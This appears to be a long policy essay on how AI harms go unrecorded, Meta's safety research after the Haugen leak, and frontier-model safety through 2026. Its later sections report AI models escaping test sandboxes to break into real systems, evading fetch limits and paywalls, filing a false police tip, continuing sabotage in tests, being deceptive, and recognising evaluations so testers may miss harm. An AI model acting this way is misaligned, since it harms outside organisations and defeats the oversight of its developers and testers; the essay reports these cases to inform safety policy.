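Real cases like the overcharging example exist, but they are seldom recorded. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added almost 150 incidents, and its editors put only five in a category that covers pricing, employment, profiling and other economic harms (AI Incident Database (2026) roundup). The five included claims about rent-setting software and the scoring of job applicants. Such harms are probably not so rare, given how many companies use software to set prices and sort applications.

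Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the gap for one harm: chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in American users. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

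They then estimated how many conversations showing signs of suicidal planning had received undesirable answers from a chatbot. They multiplied the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot by OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who have such conversations, and then by the share of undesirable answers in OpenAI's own tests. This gave about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

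Those totals are probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately difficult conversations. Most bad answers don't lead to an injury that a newspaper could report. But even if the totals were a hundred times too high, there would still have been tens of thousands of such conversations a year.

The databases could also mislead someone who wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming safer. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold in a year. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. Total harm grew because many more people used chatbots, though each conversation was less risky. The researchers have only medium confidence in this finding, which depends heavily on OpenAI's data.

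A fall in the number of reports would be just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI inflates the count, while journalists may stop covering individual failures as they become routine. Growing under-reporting is probably the larger effect, according to the study. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some were gaining attention while others came and went or declined. A theme may decline because companies have fixed the problem or because editors have lost interest. The databases still provide a minimum count and detailed cases, but a company that used them to set its priorities would largely be following news coverage.

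### Late discovery and clean records

Even a harm that journalists or regulators eventually expose can do much of its damage first. Suppose that use of a product doubles every six months and that they need 18 months to discover a fault. By then, use has doubled three times, so eight times as many people are using the product as when the fault first appeared. More than half of the use during those 18 months occurs in the last six.

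ChatGPT has grown nearly this fast. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. During 2025 the number doubled roughly every seven months.

Courts usually take longer than reporters. New Mexico's $25 billion penalty for Meta came more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica reports of March 2018. Olson (2026) points out in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that a product can spread around the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. The prospect of a huge penalty may make other companies more careful, but it does not help the people who used the product before the verdict.

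Companies and regulators may also take too much comfort from a record without incidents. Suppose a system has run *n* times without an accident, and each run has the same independent chance, *p*, of causing one. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than 5% if *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence.

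For an ordinary harm, this limit may be good enough. After 10,000 conversations without a dangerous reply, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that held a million conversations a day could give 300 dangerous replies, but the company would have plenty of cases to learn from.

The company might not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe. If a laboratory has gone 1,000 days without a catastrophic accident, that record alone supports 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.3% a day. At 0.3% a day, the chance of an accident in the next year would be about two in three. The true risk may be far lower, but it would take other evidence to show that. The laboratory would need about three million runs without an accident to show, with the same confidence, that the risk is below one in a million per run. A new version of an AI model may also behave differently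 from the old one, so the earlier runs may be weak evidence of its safety.

### Repairs that fit the story

Exposure can also distort how a company responds to the harms it does learn about, because the quickest response is often to remove the particular example that reporters or officials have found. Meta deleted its chatbot rules on romantic talk with children but kept others that Reuters had questioned. X blocked searches for Taylor Swift, which did nothing for less famous women.

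The best evidence comes from Japan, where internal documents record that Meta staff meant to keep scam ads out of the regulators' searches. A regulator who repeated a search would have found fewer scam ads even if most of them remained on the platform.

Companies sometimes fix more than the examples reported to them. Google's new default settings after the 2017 boycott covered all advertisers, and the privacy reviews in the FTC's 2019 order covered every new Facebook product. In both cases, someone with power over the company had asked for more than the removal of an example. OpenAI's promise after an update made ChatGPT flatter users also applied to all future releases, although nobody had forced the company to make it.

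These examples can't show how often companies choose the narrow repair, because reporters are more likely to write about a problem that persists than about one a company has quietly fixed everywhere. A better check is to test close variants of the original complaint, as researchers did when they misspelled searches about eating disorders on Instagram.

### Meta's research after the leak

Frances Haugen's leak showed the public what Instagram's researchers had found about teenagers, but it also gave Meta a reason to do less of this research. On September 15, 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on the findings, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He said that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought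 Meta deserved praise for its studies but expected the media to use them to accuse it of doing too little.

The email became public shortly before New Mexico's trial against Meta. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, also describes the replies. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, thought it was responsible to continue the research but suggested limiting it to problems with a clear statistical link to Meta's products. Guy Rosen, who led the company's integrity work, set out several options. The mildest, which the executives chose, was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive subjects, giving Meta more control over who saw their work. The most extreme was to disband the teams and hire outsiders when necessary.

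9to5Mac's headline, *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, goes further than Zuckerberg's email, in which he raised a question but ordered no cuts. But the email is strong evidence that exposure discourages research, because he connected the two himself.

Former employees say Meta's lawyers then took much more control of its research. Jason Sattizahn, who researched safety in Meta's virtual reality products, told senators in written answers that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after Haugen's disclosures and edited the results (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He also said that they stopped some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Savage (2025), another former researcher, told senators that lawyers had prevented some work and edited other work to obscure its findings. The two were among six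 current and former employees who made such allegations, according to the AFP news report *Former Meta researchers* (2025).

Meta denied that its lawyers edit results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the six had carried out many of those studies themselves, and that their complaint was about what they were allowed to ask and report. Meta's figure is evidence that safety research continued, but it doesn't show which questions the researchers had to leave out.

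Documents from a lawsuit support part of the researchers' account. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams examined four documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in which Meta researchers discussed legal advice about studies of teenagers. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* lists the lawyers' instructions, including to "remove," "block" and "limit" research. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, and ruled that the company could not withhold the documents from the District. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct.

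In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and ruled that they were protected. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, stresses that neither court found any destruction of evidence and that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still exist. It also argues that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless wording that an opponent could use in court. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That July, the District's appeals court found no clear and indisputable error in Williams's order and declined to overturn it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

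The courts disagreed about whether Meta could keep the advice secret, which is a separate question from whether the advice affected research. Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages before Williams. Even if every original report survives, a safety team may never see a finding that lawyers removed from its copy, and there are no results to recover from studies that were never done.

The leak's role in causing all this is less clear. In the four documents, the lawyers worried about lawsuits and government investigations, some of which Haugen's disclosures had helped bring about, so the leak may have been an indirect cause. But Meta's reluctance probably began before the leak. Its experiment on quitting Facebook, which it ended after unwelcome results, dates from 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

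A company may also keep doing research but publish less of it. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because the leak had shown him how others could misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok file under European law, and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their data.

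There is strong evidence that Meta tightened its control over sensitive research after the leak, and good evidence that lawyers altered or blocked some of it. Nobody has shown that the total amount of research fell. The evidence comes from one company, but others face the same incentive. After Meta lost two court cases in March 2026, CNBC observed that internal research could become a liability, in an article quoted on Currier's blog. CNBC also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had since hired many researchers to study the effects of their own models. Olson expects records of internal warnings and tests to influence judges and juries in cases against AI companies too.

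If courts and reporters punish companies only for harms they have documented, a company that never investigates will look safer than a competitor that does. But a company can't fairly cite this incentive as a reason to keep its existing findings secret, since the public would probably never have learned of Instagram's research without the leak.

### Real harms and speculative ones

Defenders of incident-driven safety can argue that exposure at least directs money and staff to harms that have happened. Engineers can imagine many ways for a product to go wrong, most of which will never occur. Safeguards against imaginary dangers also burden users, for example with blocked conversations and needless age checks. An actual case shows who was hurt and how, which makes it easier to design a remedy and harder for a company to deny the problem.

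Regulators and companies do sometimes fail to foresee harms. Italy's data protection authority did not anticipate the grief of Replika's users when the chatbot's character changed, and OpenAI's tests did not detect the flattery that ChatGPT's users soon noticed. But consumer groups predicted Grok's sexualised images months in advance, so a warning about a harm that has not yet happened can be more than speculation.

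The defence also assumes that the harms that come to light are a fair sample of those that occur. The incident databases suggest that they are not, and the overcharging example shows how the ranking of harms can even be reversed. Arturo Béjar's survey showed how commonly young teenagers on Instagram received unwanted sexual advances, which no count of newspaper stories could have revealed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or too widespread for individual reports. A company that used such measurements would still set its priorities by real harm, and it would include people whose cases never reached a reporter.

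Exposure works best for harms that are sudden, visible and limited enough for a company to repair after the first few cases. The first victims are still harmed, but later users may get a better safeguard than anyone would have designed in advance. Even one case of a rare catastrophe may be unacceptable, so companies have to use other evidence to decide which dangers deserve attention, such as tests and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

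## Preventing harms from frontier AI before they are visible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test these models and use them for their own programming and research before anyone outside can try them. If a model misbehaves at that stage, no customer will see it and complain or post a screenshot. Other harms would be public at once but impossible to undo. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can't recall every copy. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, the first attack could kill thousands of people.

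Nobody has shown that a frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so companies and governments that want to prevent one have to act on indirect evidence. They got much more of this evidence in 2026.

### Break-ins the victims hadn't noticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into an organisation's real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

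All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. An older model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

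Anthropic first judged this to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a September analysis, it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an accident. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet to give it the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. By then, according to its *Building a more secure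 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Testing for dangerous abilities is itself somewhat dangerous, and these incidents probably hurt more outsiders than the same models did in many ordinary weeks of use.

### How developers test a model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour before its release. A test of dangerous abilities usually goes like this:

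1. The developer picks a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and works out which tasks a model would have to perform to help cause it.
2. Testers set the model those tasks, often with its usual safeguards switched off, because they want to know what it could do if someone got round them.
3. They compare the results with a threshold that the developer chose in advance.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and testers try to defeat them.
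5. Managers decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

Behavioural tests check whether a capable model would do something harmful without anyone wanting it to. The AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage research inside an AI company, a kind of harm no outsider would see. Some of the tests placed a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These situations are artificial, and the institute advises caution because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. The 7% rate means that the developer shouldn't rely on the model to object when something has already gone wrong, though it doesn't measure how often the model sabotages its ordinary work.

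Developers summarise such results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of whether the models might act against their developers' intentions. Readers still depend on the developer to choose the right tests and report them fairly.

### Thresholds and promises

Test results are of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to them, so several developers have published frameworks that tie particular abilities to particular safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework might require a company to protect a model's weights against theft and block dangerous answers before releasing a model that can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

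Anthropic first applied this kind of protection in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, and described the measures as precautionary and provisional. This is a fairly clear example of anticipatory safety, because no attack, lawsuit or news report had forced the decision. The extra restrictions covered a narrow set of topics, so they had little effect on ordinary users.

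A framework has the advantage that managers set the rules before they have a finished product and a launch date, but the same managers can change those rules later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, Time magazine reported. The company argued that stopping alone while its rivals continued would not make anyone safer. That may be right, but the same argument applies to almost any promise that puts one company at a disadvantage to its rivals, and it is the main reason to put such promises into law.

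### What three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose duties on frontier developers. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
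| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

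The thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. California's is a hundred trillion trillion, and the EU's is a tenth of that, so the EU covers more models. Models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, but a voluntary code of practice gives companies that follow it two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

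California's law deals most directly with models that the public never sees. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

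The California law requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, a developer whose model broke into three organisations during a test would apparently not have to report it to the state. Anthropic published its incidents voluntarily, and a less forthcoming company could probably have chosen not to disclose them.

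The penalties are also small: $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Meta's staff compared possible fines with the income from scam advertisements, and a frontier developer could similarly compare them with the income it would lose by delaying a launch. The EU's penalties are large enough to change the result of that comparison.

### Auditors by the end of the year

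An outside auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises. The auditor starts from the framework, examines test records and internal messages, questions staff, and may repeat some of the tests. The auditor then reports any gaps to the board, a regulator or the public. Neither state law requires an audit, although the EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluations in many cases.

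The White House has tried to fill this gap by agreement. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord at first had no dates. In early December the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

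- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Under Meta's settlement over teenagers, by contrast, the auditor answers to state officials who can go to court.

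Even so, an audit can be useful before the auditor has read anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a batch that its July search had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might eventually have found the batch without METR, but a company that has to hand over a complete set of records has a reason to check that the set is complete.

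### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

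This outcome is better than the one in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' misgivings. The shelving suggests that OpenAI now takes such results more seriously, at least when the tests produce clear numbers.

The decision may not have been purely anticipatory. OpenAI made it two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face. By September 1, both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So past incidents may have made OpenAI more willing to act on a warning about a future one. Outsiders also can't tell how much harm the company prevented, because holding back a harmless model looks the same to the public as holding back a dangerous one.

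### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic published a further list of things its models had done on real websites during tests and internal work. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorted them into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server
- submitting a sensitive form
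- working around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages the model could fetch.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

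In one case, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, as if it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on October 7 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

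The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The notice actually came 81 days after the submission. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) and by changing how it trains its models.

In this case, Anthropic found a problem, disclosed it and added a safeguard before any newspaper had written about it. That is better than the record of most platforms. But nobody outside the company could have pressed it to act sooner, because the only people affected by the false tip did not know a model had written it. None of the three laws clearly required Anthropic to tell the police. Companies could be required to notify anyone whose systems or work a model has interfered with, within a fixed number of days. This would cost little and would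 have covered both the Philadelphia case and the July break-ins.

### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will afterwards, and that assumption has become less safe. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

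Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never in tasks it identifies as likely tests. If it identifies 96% of test runs this way, testers will see harm in only 0.4% of all test runs, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. Repeating the same test would not correct the error.

Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. But testers can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test will do so outside it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its replies. With such access, researchers can try to suppress the model's recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes. This requires the developer's permission,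 and the White House accord's published deadlines don't specify how much access an auditor will get.

### What reporters still add

Official channels reveal only what a company records and is willing, or obliged, to hand over. In 2024 the news site Vox showed how OpenAI had limited what its former employees could say. Kelsey Piper reported on May 17 that people who left the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

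Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with similar terms, some signed by Altman. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The reporting almost certainly caused this change, since the threat had been in OpenAI's paperwork for at least a year and the change matched the complaint exactly.

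The danger lay in the company's contracts, which could have kept employees from warning anyone about a bad test result, so no test of a model would have revealed it. Some of the protections that followed are now law. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2, 2026.

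Neither law protects everyone who goes to a newspaper. California's covers reports to officials or within the company, and only by employees with safety duties, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. European rules protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A California employee in Kokotajlo's position could now speak to the attorney general with some confidence but would still take a risk by speaking to Vox.

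Reporters also notice when a voluntary system stops working. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Financial Times revealed in September 2026 that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release. A member of Parliament objected that the institute has to be able to test the most advanced models. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day after the Financial Times story, but the company had been planning a METR review since July, so the story can't have been the main reason for it. The public did learn from the story that a check many people assumed was routine depended on the company's consent.

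### Near misses in aviation

Airlines have long studied accidents that almost happened. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a controller's approach clearance as permission to descend, and flew too low for the high ground ahead. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

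In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national scheme for reports of this kind. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so from 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such power, collected the reports instead. The scheme still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes an unsafe event to NASA.
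2. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender for details.
3. They remove names and anything else that could identify the sender.
4. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and add the report to a public database.

In return, the FAA generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

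The events of 2026 resemble the Virginia crash. Anthropic's January break-in and the three later ones all happened in tests built by the same outside firm, through an internet connection that should not have existed. If someone had noticed the first and passed on a warning, the firm could have closed the connection before April. OpenAI's disclosure in July did work as such a warning, since Anthropic found its own incidents within three days. But the disclosure was public and did some damage to OpenAI's reputation, which a company might not accept for a mistake that hurt nobody. A confidential scheme would let a company warn competitors without the publicity.

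Parts of the aviation model would transfer badly to AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report is easy to anonymise, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a few details would identify any of them. The scheme would have to publish the type of failure, such as an open connection in a test environment, and leave out almost everything about the model. The reward for reporting would also have to change, because AI engineers have no licence to lose. They would need protection against dismissal, and their employers might need some assurance that an honest report won't be used as evidence in a lawsuit. That assurance would limit what the public learns from lawsuits, and much of what it knows about Meta's research on teenagers came from discovery. The FAA's exclusions offer a sensible limit, under which a company could get protection for a near miss but not for an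 accident that injured someone.

Confidentiality would also be wrong for the people affected. An anonymous report about a false tip might help other developers, but the police in Philadelphia needed to know that the false tip was the one they had received. A near-miss scheme would therefore have to be combined with a duty to notify victims.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, a danger may arrive before they are prepared. The report does not say which error governments should prefer, but it recommends several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not lead directly to disaster.

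Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case against drastic early action in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They think this will usually leave time to notice and correct problems. They distrust estimates of the chance of a catastrophe because there is no record of similar events on which to base them. They also think that attempts to confine powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

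They favour resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage whatever its source. A model that writes a polite email can't distinguish a salesperson's request from a swindler's, so a mail filter at the receiving end may protect people better than a restriction on the model. The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, and when one of the Claude models uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, the registry's security system removed it.

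The same episode also shows the limits of resilience. Fifteen real systems, including one that belonged to a security company, downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so it was online. The argument from slow adoption is even weaker for AI developers, who start using a new model as soon as it works. Most of the 2026 incidents happened at AI developers or in a test laboratory, months before a typical business would have installed the model.

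Whether to require a safeguard before any harm is visible depends a good deal on what the safeguard costs. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion in damage and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the safeguard saves an average of $500 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves $500,000. An audit that costs $10 million a year is therefore worth paying for if the chance is above 1 in 5,000. A ban on new models that halves the probability but costs the economy $10 billion a year is worth it only if the chance is above 1 in 5.

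Honest experts could defend any number in that range, so the calculation isn't enough to decide whether to ban anything. It does support measures that impose little burden or that narrow the range. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how AI fails and to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside tests fit both their view and the more worried one. The disagreement is mainly over measures that slow development or limit who may build a model.

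Regulating early costs money, and it can also write the wrong test into law. This might easily have happened if a government had required hacking tests with open internet access before the summer of 2026. California reduces this risk by making each company publish and follow its own framework rather than prescribing the tests, but a careless company can still write a weak framework.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks, though they are sometimes small. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.
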